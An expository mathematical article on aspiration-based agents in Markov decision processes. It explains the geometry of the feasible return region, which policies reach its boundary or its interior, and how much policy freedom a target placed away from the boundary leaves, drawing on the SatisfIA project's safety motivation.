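# Placing aspiration sets away from the boundary of the feasible return region

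## What are the feasible return region and an aspiration set?

An aspiration-based agent is an artificial decision-maker that tries to bring certain measured quantities into an acceptable range instead of maximizing any of them. That range is its aspiration set. The feasible return region, or feasible region, is the set of all values of these quantities that the agent could achieve on average, given its available actions and how its environment responds. Both sets lie in the same space, so the aspiration set can be in the middle of the feasible region, along an edge, or in a corner. Most of the mathematics comes from *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which presents a planning algorithm for such agents.

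### States, actions and totals

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a finite set of actions and a finite set of states, including a start state and some states that end the task. Each state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. There is normally also a reward, a single number for the agent to maximize, but here there is none. The process must be acyclic, meaning that the agent can never return to a state it has left. This still allows any task with a deadline, as long as the state includes the time.

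The agent has *d* evaluation metrics instead of a reward. A metric might be euros spent or the temperature of a room. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and reaches state *s′*, the metrics change by *f*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a vector with one entry per metric. The total is the sum of these changes over the whole task. It varies from run to run because the environment, and sometimes the agent's choice of action, is random. The expected total is the average over these runs. A larger total is not assumed to be better.

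A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance and may depend on what happened earlier. We can calculate the expected total for any fixed policy by working backwards from the end of the task, where the expected future total is zero because nothing more can accrue. At each earlier step, the expected future total is the change received at that step plus the expected total from then on, averaged over the possible actions and successor states.

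### The shape of the feasible region

Take a household robot with a fruit-buying errand and two metrics, pieces of fruit bought and euros spent. Say it has four deterministic plans:

| Plan | Pieces of fruit | Euros spent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a crate at the discount market | 20 | 10 |
| Buy a crate at the delicatessen | 20 | 50 |
| Buy a gift basket at the delicatessen | 4 | 30 |

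Plotted on a graph, these are four points. The robot can also toss a coin to choose a policy. If it stays at home on heads and goes to the discount market on tails, its expected total is 10 pieces and 5 euros, halfway between the first two points. A robot that follows one policy with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p* has an expected total of *p* times the first policy's total plus (1 − *p*) times the second's. The line segment between any two feasible points is therefore feasible too, which means the region is convex. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and Dima and colleagues show that mixtures of their expected totals fill the entire region. The region is therefore a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and for the errand it is a quadrilateral.

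The agent must toss the coin once, at the start, and follow the chosen policy throughout. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) warns that if the agent instead averages the two policies in every state, the expected return can "sag" into the interior of the polytope. For example, suppose a metric gives one point for moving twice in the same direction. Always-left and always-right each score 1, so a single coin toss between them also scores 1. An agent that picks left or right with equal probability at each step scores only a half on average.

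A policy needs memory to stick with the outcome of a coin flip, but memory does not enlarge the region in this setting. For every policy with memory, there is a memoryless one that takes each action in each state just as often on average, so the two have the same expected total. This equivalence can fail in related problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a single policy evaluated on several models of the environment, with one return per model. In that case, the return vectors achieved by history-dependent policies always form a convex set, but those achieved by stationary policies, whose rule never changes, may not.

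The polytope is familiar from work on decisions with several objectives. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) contains a proof for long-term returns, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out the corresponding geometry for average costs. As the titles suggest, that literature mostly focuses on the Pareto front, the part of the boundary where no objective can improve without another getting worse. This makes sense if more (or less) of everything is better. We can't presume that for an agent with aspirations, so the inside of the polytope is also of interest.

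Every state has a feasible region, and so does every action in a state. If the robot must buy something once it has walked into the delicatessen, its region shrinks from the quadrilateral to the line from the crate to the gift basket. The region of an action is the probability-weighted average of the regions of its possible successor states, each first shifted by the change received on the way to that state. The region of a state consists of all mixtures of the regions of its actions.

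### Fulfilling an aspiration

An aspiration set is a convex polytope that the user specifies in the space of expected totals. A policy fulfils the aspiration if its expected total from the start lies in the set. Such a policy exists if and only if the aspiration set overlaps the feasible region.

Dima and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping instruction, to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most one euro each. There are three metrics: oranges *o*, apples *a* and cost *c*. The instruction becomes

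*o* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ 0, *o* + *a* = 10, *c* ≤ *o* + *a*.

There is no exchange rate between oranges and euros, and the agent never adds the metrics into a score. The shape of the set captures the trade-offs the user accepts. The set also needs a lower limit on cost, such as *c* ≥ 0, because a polytope must be bounded. The price limit applies to the total bill, so a three-euro orange is fine if the other nine pieces are cheap enough.

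The robot can fulfil the instruction in expectation without ever bringing home ten apples. If it tosses a coin between staying at home and buying a crate of twenty apples, its expected haul is ten apples for five euros, but it always returns with either none or twenty. This may be tolerable for a weekly errand, since apples keep and surpluses and shortfalls tend to cancel out, but an expectation is a rather weak guarantee for a task that happens once.

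Goals about probabilities fit the same format. If a metric is 1 when the task ends in a certain kind of state and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of ending in that kind of state. A user can then ask for a good outcome with probability at least 0.95 and a bad one with probability at most 0.01.

How this differs from ordinary goals is easiest to see with a single metric, where the feasible region shrinks to an interval between the lowest and the highest achievable expected total. *aspiration based q learning*, a report on an earlier internship project, makes the comparison with apple picking: one agent harvests as many apples as possible, another harvests at least a given number, and a third harvests that number in expectation. Put back into the fruit errand, where anything from 0 to 20 pieces is feasible:

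- "As many as possible" picks out the single point 20.
- "At least 10" accepts everything from 10 to 20. This is satisficing, and the maximum still counts as a success.
- "10 in expectation" picks out the point 10, and a user who wants some leeway can widen it to an interval such as 9 to 11.

The maximizer's goal is always at the upper end of the interval, and the satisficer's goal always includes that end. The user can keep the goal away from both ends only in the last case.

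Other designs also avoid maximization. A decision transformer, a neural network that predicts actions, uses a single number as its target for the expected return. Active inference, an approach with roots in neuroscience, uses a probability distribution over observations as its target. Dima and colleagues consider a single number too restrictive for many applications and a distribution too broad for formal study, and place convex aspiration sets between the two.

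### Reference policies and the reference simplex

A region with four corners is easy to handle, but real problems are much harder. With just twenty states in which the agent has to act and three actions in each, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) deterministic policies, and many of them may lie at corners of the feasible region. The planner would also need such a region for every state and every action.

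The algorithm works with a simpler shape inside the feasible region. A simplex is the polytope with the fewest corners for its dimension. With one metric it is a line segment, with two a triangle, with three a tetrahedron, and with *d* metrics it has *d* + 1 corners. The planner picks *d* + 1 reference policies and computes their expected totals from every state and after every action. These totals span the reference simplex, which lies within the feasible region because the agent can reach any point in it by mixing the reference policies.

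Two further properties make the substitution work. First, every point in a state's reference simplex is a mixture of points in the simplices of its actions, and a similar relation links each action to the states that may follow it. An agent that starts with a target inside the simplex can therefore always find a feasible target for the next step. Second, each point of a (non-degenerate) simplex corresponds to exactly one set of mixing weights on the corners, so the planner can carry a point from one simplex to the next by keeping the weights and swapping the corners. This is harder with a polytope that has surplus corners, because a point may correspond to more than one set of weights. With simplices, the computing effort grows linearly with the number of possible state–action–successor combinations and polynomially with the number of metrics.

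The choice of reference policies matters. In the fruit errand, suppose the aspiration is ten pieces for at most ten euros. At ten pieces, the full quadrilateral allows expected bills from 5 to 37.50 euros. The triangle formed by staying at home and the two crates covers 5 to 25 euros, which includes every feasible bill the user accepts. If the gift basket replaces the discount crate, the triangle covers only 25 to 37.50 euros. The aspiration is still feasible, but it lies outside the triangle, so the planner can no longer find it.

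To avoid this, Dima and colleagues search for reference policies around a chosen point of the aspiration set. They pick an arbitrary direction from that point and compute a deterministic policy whose expected total lies roughly in that direction. They then repeat this in directions that the policies found so far leave uncovered, until *d* + 1 of the totals enclose the point. They have no proof of how long this takes. In simulations with one to eight metrics and a thousand random environments for each number of metrics, the average number of tries stayed below 2*d* + 1, the number expected if the totals fell in random directions around the point. Those environments were small, regular trees with ten time steps, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. With a single metric, no search is needed because the minimizing and maximizing policies can serve as the reference policies, and the simplex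 is the whole feasible interval.

A point on the edge of the simplex can therefore lie inside the feasible region. For example, ten pieces for 25 euros lies on an edge of the first triangle but well inside the quadrilateral. Ten pieces for 5 euros lies on the edge of both.

### Where the approach comes from

*Aspiration based q learning* came out of a two-month internship in 2023 under the mathematician Jobst Heitzig. The work continued as SatisfIA, a project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its partners are the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SPAR. The team has about fifteen part-time volunteers, and four of them wrote the 2024 paper.

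The SatisfIA project argues against maximization first because it is hard to specify the right thing to maximize. Many tasks have several aspects that can't be reduced to one number, and people's preferences are hard to learn and combine. If the number is slightly wrong, a capable maximizer will find the places where it is wrong. This worry is close to what the AI safety literature calls edge instantiation, the tendency of a best-scoring solution to be an extreme case that its designers never had in mind. The project also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It would rather ask a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP than have it maximize a complicated function of the two.

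Taken literally, Goodhart's law is also an objection to aspirations, since a range is still a target. The project's reply is that a range is usually easier to hit than a maximum, which leaves the agent some freedom that its designers can use to make it do the job more safely. This safer behaviour is a hope. The 2024 paper proves the narrower claim that the expected total will end up in the aspiration set if the model of the environment is correct and the aspiration set intersects the reference simplex.

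That guarantee does not determine where the set should be. The set may lie deep inside the feasible region, run along the boundary, or consist of a single corner, in which case the agent is again maximizing something. Even the shopping instruction's set touches the boundary, because it permits a basket of ten oranges and no apples, and a robot that cannot sell fruit cannot end up with fewer than zero apples. A user who writes down a harmless-looking aspiration has therefore already chosen where to place the set, probably without noticing. Whether it would be better to keep the whole set away from the boundary depends first on which policies lead to it.

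## What kind of policy reaches the boundary, and what kind reaches the interior?

With a single metric, the feasible region is an interval, and an agent reaches its boundary, the two endpoints, by minimizing or maximizing the metric. With more metrics, the boundary is a closed curve or surface, and most points on it do not require any metric to be at its highest or lowest value. Every policy that reaches the boundary still maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, whereas a policy that lands in the interior maximizes no such sum.

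### Supporting hyperplanes

Give each metric a weight, which may be positive, negative or zero, as long as the weights are not all zero. An expected total *x* then has the score

*w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …,

with one term per metric. A policy is a maximizer if, for some choice of weights, no feasible total has a higher score than its own. This covers minimizing as well, because minimizing a metric is the same as maximizing it with a weight of −1.

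Suppose a policy's expected total *b* lies on the boundary. The region is a polytope, so each of its flat sides has an inequality *w* · *x* ≤ *c* that every feasible total satisfies. If *w* · *b* < *c* held for every side, we could move *b* slightly in any direction without leaving the region, so *b* would be an interior point. Therefore *w* · *b* = *c* for at least one side. No feasible total scores more than *c* with that side's weights, so the policy maximizes that weighted score.

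The equation *w* · *x* = *c* describes a line if there are two metrics, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. It is a supporting hyperplane because it touches the region at *b* and the whole region lies on one side of it. The proof is easy for a polytope, but the supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees such a hyperplane at every boundary point of any convex set, including sets with curved sides.

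In the fruit errand, the coin toss between staying at home and buying the discount crate is on the boundary because it maximizes a score, the number of pieces minus twice the euros spent. Staying at home and the discount crate both score 0, while the gift basket scores −56 and the delicatessen crate −80. The coin-tossing robot is therefore a perfect maximizer for someone who values a piece of fruit at exactly 50 cents and doesn't care whether the robot stays at home or buys the discount crate.

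Now suppose that a policy's expected total *x* lies in the interior, and pick any weights *w*. There are feasible points on every side of *x*, so *x* + *εw* is feasible too if *ε* is a small enough positive number. Its score is

*w* · (*x* + *εw*) = *w* · *x* + *ε*(*w* · *w*),

which is higher than the score of *x*, because *w* · *w* is a sum of squares and the weights are not all zero. Some other policy therefore does better. The weights were arbitrary, so the policy maximizes no weighted sum at all. A robot that expects 10 pieces for 15 euros is in this position: whatever the exchange rate between fruit and money, it could have done better.

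This result needs a small change if the region is flat. Once the robot has walked into the delicatessen, its region is the segment from the crate to the gift basket, and every point on it satisfies euros = 25 + 1.25 × pieces. The weighted sum "euros minus 1.25 times pieces" is 25 whatever the robot does, so every policy trivially maximizes it. The result holds again if we ignore weighted sums that are constant over the region and count everything between the two ends of the segment as interior. Dima and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their reference simplices have full dimension, which they expect to be true almost surely if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences.

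The result also applies only to weighted sums. A policy that lands on an interior point *t* still maximizes at least one other score, the negative distance between its expected total and *t*. But that score is highest at *t*, so it gives the agent no reason to push any metric further.

### Which maximizers are on the boundary?

If the user wants more fruit for less money, the Pareto front of the errand's quadrilateral is only one of its four sides, the one from staying at home to the discount crate. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* gives a general test for whether a face belongs to the front. A face is the set of feasible totals that tie for the highest score under some weights, so it may be a corner, an edge or a whole side. It belongs to the front if and only if we can combine the weights of the sides that meet there, using non-negative coefficients, into weights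 that are positive for every objective.

Plans on the rest of the boundary maximize stranger goals. The gift basket, four pieces for 30 euros, is the unique best plan for someone who wants to spend as much as possible but would give up three euros of spending to avoid a piece of fruit. Nobody is likely to ask for this, but an agent guided by an aspiration set can still end up there if the set touches the feasible region only at that corner.

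A boundary policy maximizes the score under the weights *w*, so it must take an action that is optimal for those weights in every state it might reach. If it had some chance of reaching a state where it took a worse action, switching to a better one and continuing optimally from there would raise the overall score, which is already at its maximum. For every choice of weights, an interior policy takes a suboptimal action in at least one state it might reach.

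An agent that averages always-left and always-right in every state loses half the score because each policy can act badly in states it never reaches. For example, always-right would go right after a step to the left and miss the point for moving twice in the same direction. It never takes that first step to the left, but the averaged policy sometimes does. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* avoids this problem by assuming that the task may start in any state. Two maximizers for the same weights must then act optimally everywhere, so an agent can average them state by state and stay on the same face.

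When a lottery picks a policy at the start, its score is the average of the scores of the policies in it. This average can reach the maximum only if every policy in the lottery does. A lottery that reaches the boundary therefore contains only policies that maximize the score for the same weights. A lottery that reaches the interior may contain policies that maximize the score for different weights, so an interior target does not by itself rule out extreme plans.

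### Lemma 1

Dima and colleagues describe the region through its simplest policies, those that are deterministic (they never randomize) and memoryless (they look only at the current state). Their Lemma 1 is the formal version of the earlier claim that mixtures of these policies fill the whole region. For any state *s*,

𝒱(*s*) = conv{ *V*^π(*s*) : π ∈ Π^p }.

Here 𝒱(*s*) is the feasible region from *s*, *V*^π(*s*) is the expected future total from *s* under policy π, and Π^p is the set of deterministic memoryless policies. The symbol conv denotes the convex hull, which is the set of all mixtures of the given points.

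The proof first replaces any policy that has memory with its memoryless equivalent. The two share an occupancy measure, the list of how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. In an acyclic task these averages are simply probabilities, and the memoryless policy chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

P(visit *s* and take *a*) / P(visit *s*).

The same idea works for average costs over an endless task, where *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* reduces the search for a maximizer to a linear program over the polytope of occupancy measures.

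A polytope is the convex hull of its corners, and we can show that a deterministic policy reaches each corner. For any corner, we can choose weights that make it the only highest-scoring point. Using the weighted sum of the metrics as an ordinary reward, we can then work backwards from the end of the task and choose one best action in each state. Randomizing cannot improve the score, since an average over several actions never exceeds the best of them. The resulting policy is deterministic and has the highest score, so it reaches that corner exactly.

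Lemma 1 also justifies the planner's use of deterministic reference policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in *d* dimensions is a mixture of at most *d* + 1 points of that set. So if an aspiration set overlaps the feasible region, there are *d* + 1 deterministic memoryless policies whose simplex also overlaps the aspiration set. The lemma does not provide a method for finding these policies.

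Much of this also holds outside finite tasks. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) consider processes that run forever and almost any payoff whose expectation is finite under every policy. They prove that a lottery over at most *d* + 1 deterministic policies, possibly with memory, can achieve every feasible vector of expected payoffs. With two metrics and a closed, bounded region, two policies are enough for any boundary point. The same reasoning applies to finite tasks with more metrics, where *d* policies are enough for any boundary point because it lies on a face of dimension at most *d* − 1.

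When the region has finitely many corners, a single set of weights is enough to single out any one of them, but when it has infinitely many, it may not be. Main and Randour construct an example with corners at (0, 2) and (1, 2), and an infinite sequence of others, (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and so on, that converges to (1, 2). The only line that supports the region at (1, 2) is horizontal and also passes through (0, 2), so no weighted sum singles out (1, 2). A deterministic policy can still reach it, but the agent has to maximize the second metric and then break the tie by maximizing the first.

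### Three days, three actions

A small example shows that randomized policies can reach some boundary points and that deterministic policies can reach some interior points.

On each of three days, an agent picks one of three actions. A adds (1, 0) to the agent's total, B adds (0, 1), and C adds nothing. The state records only the day. The feasible region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The agent reaches these corners by repeating C, A and B, respectively, every day.

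Each side of the triangle corresponds to an action that the agent never takes. The side from (3, 0) to (0, 3) corresponds to policies that never take C, which maximize the sum of the two metrics. Policies that never take A minimize the first metric, and policies that never take B minimize the second. A policy reaches the interior if and only if it has some chance of taking each of the three actions at some point.

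| Expected total | Where it lies | Deterministic policy | Lottery over different plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | corner | AAA | none |
| (2, 1) | side | AAB | AAA with probability 2/3, BBB with 1/3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | side | none | AAA or BBB, each with probability 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | interior | ABC | AAA, BBB or CCC, each with probability 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | interior | none | ABC or CCC, each with probability 1/2 |

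Corners are the only points that some deterministic policy is guaranteed to reach, though other policies may reach them too. If two discount markets sold the same crate at the same price, a robot could choose between them by coin toss and its expected total would still be at the corner. The three-day example has no such ties at the corners, so AAA is the only policy that reaches (3, 0).

A deterministic policy may or may not reach a given boundary point between the corners. AAB reaches (2, 1), but no deterministic policy reaches (1.5, 1.5), because deterministic policies here produce only whole-number returns. Main and Randour give a more realistic example. A commuter can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike, and wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90% while keeping the average journey below 27. No deterministic policy meets both demands, but a lottery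 between always waiting for the train and switching to the bicycle after two attempts does. Moving the lottery's result as far as possible towards better punctuality and shorter journeys leads to a boundary point that still meets both demands, so no deterministic policy can reach it.

The interior is just as mixed. The agent hits (1, 1) by doing A, B and C once each, without any randomness. It can also draw one of AAA, BBB and CCC with equal probability, which gives the same expected total but never the same actual one. In each metric, the lottery's result is 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

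(1/3) × 3² − 1² = 2.

The variance of ABC is 0. A third policy draws A, B or C independently each day with equal probability. Like the other two, it has an expected total of (1, 1), but its variance is 2/3 in each metric. The first step of Lemma 1 would replace the lottery with this memoryless policy, since both take each action with probability 1/3 on each day. The replacement preserves the expected total, as the lemma requires, but cuts the variance to a third of the lottery's.

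The example is unusual because the corners (3, 0) and (0, 3) are neighbours, yet their policies differ on all three days. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* proves that, for discounted returns and almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring corners belong to deterministic policies that differ in only one state. The triangle is an exception because every day is worth the same. If B added 1.1 on the first day, 1 on the second and 0.9 on the third, the long side would bend into three shorter edges, from AAA to BAA to BBA to BBB. The policies at the two ends of each edge would then differ on a single day, and an agent could reach any point on the edge by randomizing on that day alone.

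An interior policy can also behave almost exactly like a boundary policy, although the theorem separates them sharply. An agent that follows AAA with probability 0.99 and ABC with probability 0.01 expects (2.98, 0.01). This is an interior point, so the policy maximizes no weighted sum, but in 99 runs out of 100 it is indistinguishable from a maximizer. The distance to the boundary is what matters in practice. If we scale the weights so that *w* · *w* = 1, an interior policy falls short of the best possible score by at least that distance for any weights, and by exactly that distance for the weights of the nearest side.

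### How a deterministic policy can land inside

Backward induction, the standard way to find a best policy, produces deterministic policies, yet the deterministic policy ABC ends up in the interior. This can happen because the feasible region is a projection of a set with more dimensions. A policy is fully described by its occupancy measure, which has one entry for every combination of state and action, nine in the three-day example. The expected total reduces these nine numbers to two. Deterministic policies are corners of the set of occupancy measures, but a projection can send a corner to the interior. For example, if light shines along one of a cube's long diagonals, the shadow is a hexagon, and two of the eight corners fall in the middle.

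In the larger space, deterministic policies are always at the corners. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that their occupancy measures are exactly the vertices of the polytope of all occupancy measures. So for every deterministic policy, there is a reward on states and actions that only its occupancy measure maximizes. For ABC, one such reward gives one point for A on the first day, one for B on the second and one for C on the third. No weighting of the two metrics produces this reward, which is why ABC can be in the interior of the triangle.

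Whether a policy is extreme thus depends on what the user measures. If the user added the day-by-day reward as a third metric, the region would become three-dimensional and ABC would move to one of its corners, even though the agent would behave the same way. If the target is interior, the agent can't be maximizing any combination of the chosen metrics, but it may still be maximizing something else.

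A similarly named set in reinforcement learning has quite different properties. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) plots a policy's value under a single reward from each possible state, so the axes are states, not metrics. The resulting set is generally not convex. A deterministic policy need not be at a vertex, and some vertices may come only from stochastic policies. Claims about corners and determinism therefore don't transfer between this set and the feasible return region.

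### Inaction is a corner too

A policy at the boundary can be excessive, but it can also do nothing at all. At two corners of the triangle, AAA and BBB each maximize one metric. The third corner is CCC, at (0, 0), where the agent does nothing for three days. CCC is the unique maximizer if both weights are −1, so it is geometrically as extreme as the other two. The robot that stays at home is also at a corner of its quadrilateral, because no other plan spends so little.

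An aspiration set away from the boundary therefore excludes doing nothing as well as doing too much, which is awkward if inaction is the safe fallback. In the triangle, any agent with an interior target must take both A and B with positive probability, even if both have side effects that nobody measured.

This happens because the metrics in these examples can only go up. Suppose the agent also had actions that add (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The region would then be a diamond with corners at (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3), and doing nothing would be at its centre. Fruit bought and money spent behave like the triangle. Room temperature is more like the diamond, at least if the house has both a heater and an air conditioner, because leaving both off usually gives a temperature somewhere in the middle.

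## How much freedom does a target inside the region leave?

An agent with a target inside the region can act suboptimally in many different ways and still meet the target, whereas a maximizer has to act optimally for its weights in every state it might reach. The SatisfIA project wants designers to use this freedom to select safer policies, so the amount of freedom matters.

### The dimension argument

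The project treats the set of all policies, including randomized ones, as a solid body in a space with *N* dimensions, where *N* is large. The policies that meet a given goal form part of this body.

- If the goal is to maximize a metric, there is typically only one such policy, or a set with far fewer than *N* dimensions.
- If the goal is to make the expected total equal a certain value, the policy has to satisfy one equation, which typically leaves *N* − 1 dimensions. Like a flat sheet in a room, this set still has no volume.
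- If the goal is an interval of expected totals, the set has all *N* dimensions and a positive volume.

This is one reason the project prefers intervals to exact values. A policy that hits a value exactly has to be very precise, which makes it special and, in the project's view, potentially dangerous.

With *d* metrics, an exact target removes *d* dimensions from the set of successful policies instead of one. A goal that seems to allow many outcomes can also impose an exact equation. The shopping instruction from earlier allows any mix of oranges and apples but requires exactly ten pieces in total, so the set of successful policies has one dimension fewer than the set of all policies. Asking for nine to eleven pieces would restore that dimension.

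The argument separates maximization from everything else, but it barely helps us decide where to place the target. If the feasible totals run from 0 to 20, a target of 19.99 leaves *N* − 1 dimensions, just as a target of 10 does. An interval from 19.9 to 20 has full dimension, although it includes the maximum. To compare these goals, we need to know how large the sets are.

### Counting action sequences

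Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and says yes or no at each one. A yes adds 1 to the total and a no adds nothing. The number of sequences with a total of *j* is the number of ways to choose which *j* steps get a yes, 20! / (*j*! (20 − *j*)!).

| Total | Sequences that reach it | Opening steps the agent can choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | 2 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 5 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 10 |

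The counts are symmetric, so a total of 20 also has a single sequence. The last column gives the number of steps the agent can choose freely at the start and still be able to reach the target. With a target of 5, for example, the agent can say yes in all of the first five steps and still reach the target by saying no for the rest of the task. With a target of 0 or 20, a wrong first step puts the target out of reach.

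Intervals of the same width can leave very different amounts of choice. Of the 1,048,576 sequences, 520,676 (about half) have a total from 9 to 11, but only 211 have a total from 18 to 20.

These numbers leave out randomized policies. No sequence has a total of 2.5, but infinitely many lotteries over sequences have an expected total of 2.5. Since we can't count these lotteries, we can compare the volumes of the sets they form.

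### The Brunn–Minkowski bound

Volume should be measured in the polytope of occupancy measures, or average state–action frequencies. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, describe this polytope with linear constraints. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from earlier states, and no frequency may be negative. They also show that the expected total return is linear in these frequencies. It is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because the probability of reaching a later state depends on earlier choices.

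Another advantage of occupancy measures is that they are the same for two policies that differ only in states neither policy reaches, so we don't count that difference as freedom.

Each combination of state and action has one frequency, and each state adds one equation. A problem with twenty states and three actions in each therefore has a polytope of 60 − 20 = 40 dimensions, if the agent can reach every state. The policies with a particular expected total form a flat slice through it. With two metrics, a slice through the interior has 38 dimensions. In general, let *k* be the dimension of such a slice.

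Now take a boundary point *b* and an interior point *c*, and move a fraction *t* of the way from *b* to *c*:

*x* = (1 − *t*)*b* + *tc*.

With probability 1 − *t*, the agent follows a fixed policy that achieves *b*, and with probability *t*, it follows some policy that achieves *c*. The expected total of this lottery is *x*, whichever policy for *c* we choose. The slice at *x* therefore contains a copy of the slice at *c*, scaled down by *t* in each of its *k* dimensions, so the volume of the slice at *x* is at least *t*<sup>*k*</sup> times the volume of the slice at *c*.

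This argument uses only one boundary policy. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem uses all of them and gives a better bound. Cordero-Erausquin and Eskenazis (2025), in *Concavity principles for weighted marginals*, state the inequality for general sets, and for these slices it becomes

vol(*x*)<sup>1/*k*</sup> ≥ (1 − *t*) vol(*b*)<sup>1/*k*</sup> + *t* vol(*c*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>,

where vol stands for the *k*-dimensional volume of a slice. If the slice at *b* has fewer than *k* dimensions, as it does when only one policy reaches *b*, the first term on the right is zero and we are back at *t*<sup>*k*</sup>.

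The theorem holds for any number of metrics. *Cone-volume measure and stability* (2014) uses it to show that the volume of parallel slices is positive at every interior point and log-concave (its logarithm is a concave function). Along any straight line through the feasible region, freedom therefore can't rise again once it has started to fall.

For *k* = 20, the bound is rather loose. Suppose the yes-or-no task has 21 steps, the agent may randomize, and the state records only the step. The occupancy polytope is then a 21-dimensional cube, with one probability of saying yes for each step, so the slices have 20 dimensions. Let *b* be a total of 0 and *c* the middle total, 10.5. The table compares the guaranteed share of the freedom at *c* with the actual share, which we can calculate exactly for a cube.

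| Fraction *t* | Expected total | Guaranteed share, *t*<sup>20</sup> | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.00000095 | 0.00025 |
| 0.7 | 7.35 | 0.0008 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 9.45 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

For a target halfway from the boundary to the centre, the bound guarantees about 1/1,000,000 of the freedom available at the centre, while the true share is about 1/4,000. The bound is so low because it counts only lotteries that contain one fixed boundary policy. It also gets weaker for larger problems, since *k* grows with the number of states and actions.

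Still, the actual shares are small too. Most of the freedom is near the peak, so a target just off the boundary gains very little volume, even though it gains all the dimensions predicted by the SatisfIA argument.

The peak need not be at the geometric centre of the feasible region. If the agent in the 20-step task had two different ways of saying no, there would be 2<sup>20 − *j*</sup> times as many sequences with a total of *j*. The most common totals would then be 6 and 7 instead of 10.

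The peak can even be on the boundary, where a maximizer has the most freedom, at least by this measure. Suppose a robot can stay at home or buy 20 apples at either of two identical markets. For an expected total of 0, it must always stay at home. For a total of 20, it can split its visits between the two markets in any proportion. For a total of 10, it goes shopping only half the time, so the slice is half as long as at 20.

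The occupancy polytope in this example is a triangle, and the slice through its centroid is two thirds as long as the largest slice. *Applications of Grünbaum-type inequalities* (2018) recounts that Makai and Martini conjectured, and Fradelizi later proved, a sharp lower bound on the size of a slice through the centroid relative to the largest slice.

The two markets also show a weakness in using volume to measure freedom. Volume depends on how the designer lists the actions, so a second market that sells the same apples adds volume without adding any choice worth having. Whether a larger set of policies contains safer ones is a separate question that depends on the quantities the target leaves out.

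### Freedom in a single step

The planner uses its freedom without computing these volumes. At each step, it chooses an action by some other criterion, then mixes in a second action to correct the expected total.

For example, suppose a designer would like the agent to take an action that can yield an expected total anywhere from 2 to 6, depending on what the agent does afterwards. Another action always yields 10. If the target is 5, the agent can take the preferred action with certainty. If the target *E* is between 6 and 10, it has to mix the two, and the preferred action's largest possible probability is

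*p* = (10 − *E*) / (10 − 6).

This probability is 0.5 for a target of 8 and 0.025 for 9.9. For a target of 10, the highest total available, it is zero, and no secondary criterion can affect which of the two actions the agent takes. The probability falls steadily to zero as the target approaches the boundary.

The mixture lets the agent avoid maximizing in this step but can force it to maximize for the rest of the task. With a target of 8, an agent that draws the preferred action must then aim for 6, the most that action can yield.

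A post from the SatisfIA project, *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, gives an example in which a robot wants 2.5 apples in expectation. It can stay at home or walk to a market that sells apples in packs of three and buy one or two packs. If it considers only these options, it walks with probability 5/6 and then always buys one pack. It can also take public transport, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, so the expected total is between 2 and 4. Since 2.5 lies inside that interval, the robot can always choose public transport. If it arrives in time, it aims for 3.75 apples, which leaves it free to buy one pack or two.

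Dima and colleagues extend the idea to *d* metrics. Their planner picks one candidate action freely from all the available actions, and *d* + 1 counteracting candidates, one for each corner of the reference simplex. It gives each candidate an action-aspiration, a copy of the current aspiration set that it shifts and, if necessary, shrinks until the copy fits what the action can achieve. A linear program then finds probabilities *p*<sub>0</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*d*+1</sub> such that

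*p*<sub>0</sub>ℰ<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>ℰ<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*d*+1</sub>ℰ<sub>*d*+1</sub> ⊆ ℰ,

where ℰ is the current aspiration set and ℰ<sub>*i*</sub> is the action-aspiration of candidate *i*. Among all solutions, the program chooses one with the largest *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of the free candidate. With a single metric, it gives zero probability to the counteracting candidate on the same side as the free one, so the agent mixes just two actions, as in the example above.

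The proof that this program always has a solution uses only the counteracting candidates, with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0. The planner thus guarantees that the agent will fulfil its aspiration, but it doesn't guarantee any freedom in a particular step. If the target is a single point on a side of the reference simplex, every counteracting candidate pulls the expected total along that side or inwards. None can compensate for a free action that also pulls inwards, so such an action gets probability zero. This can happen even when the target is well inside the feasible region, as with the fruit errand's target of ten pieces for 25 euros.

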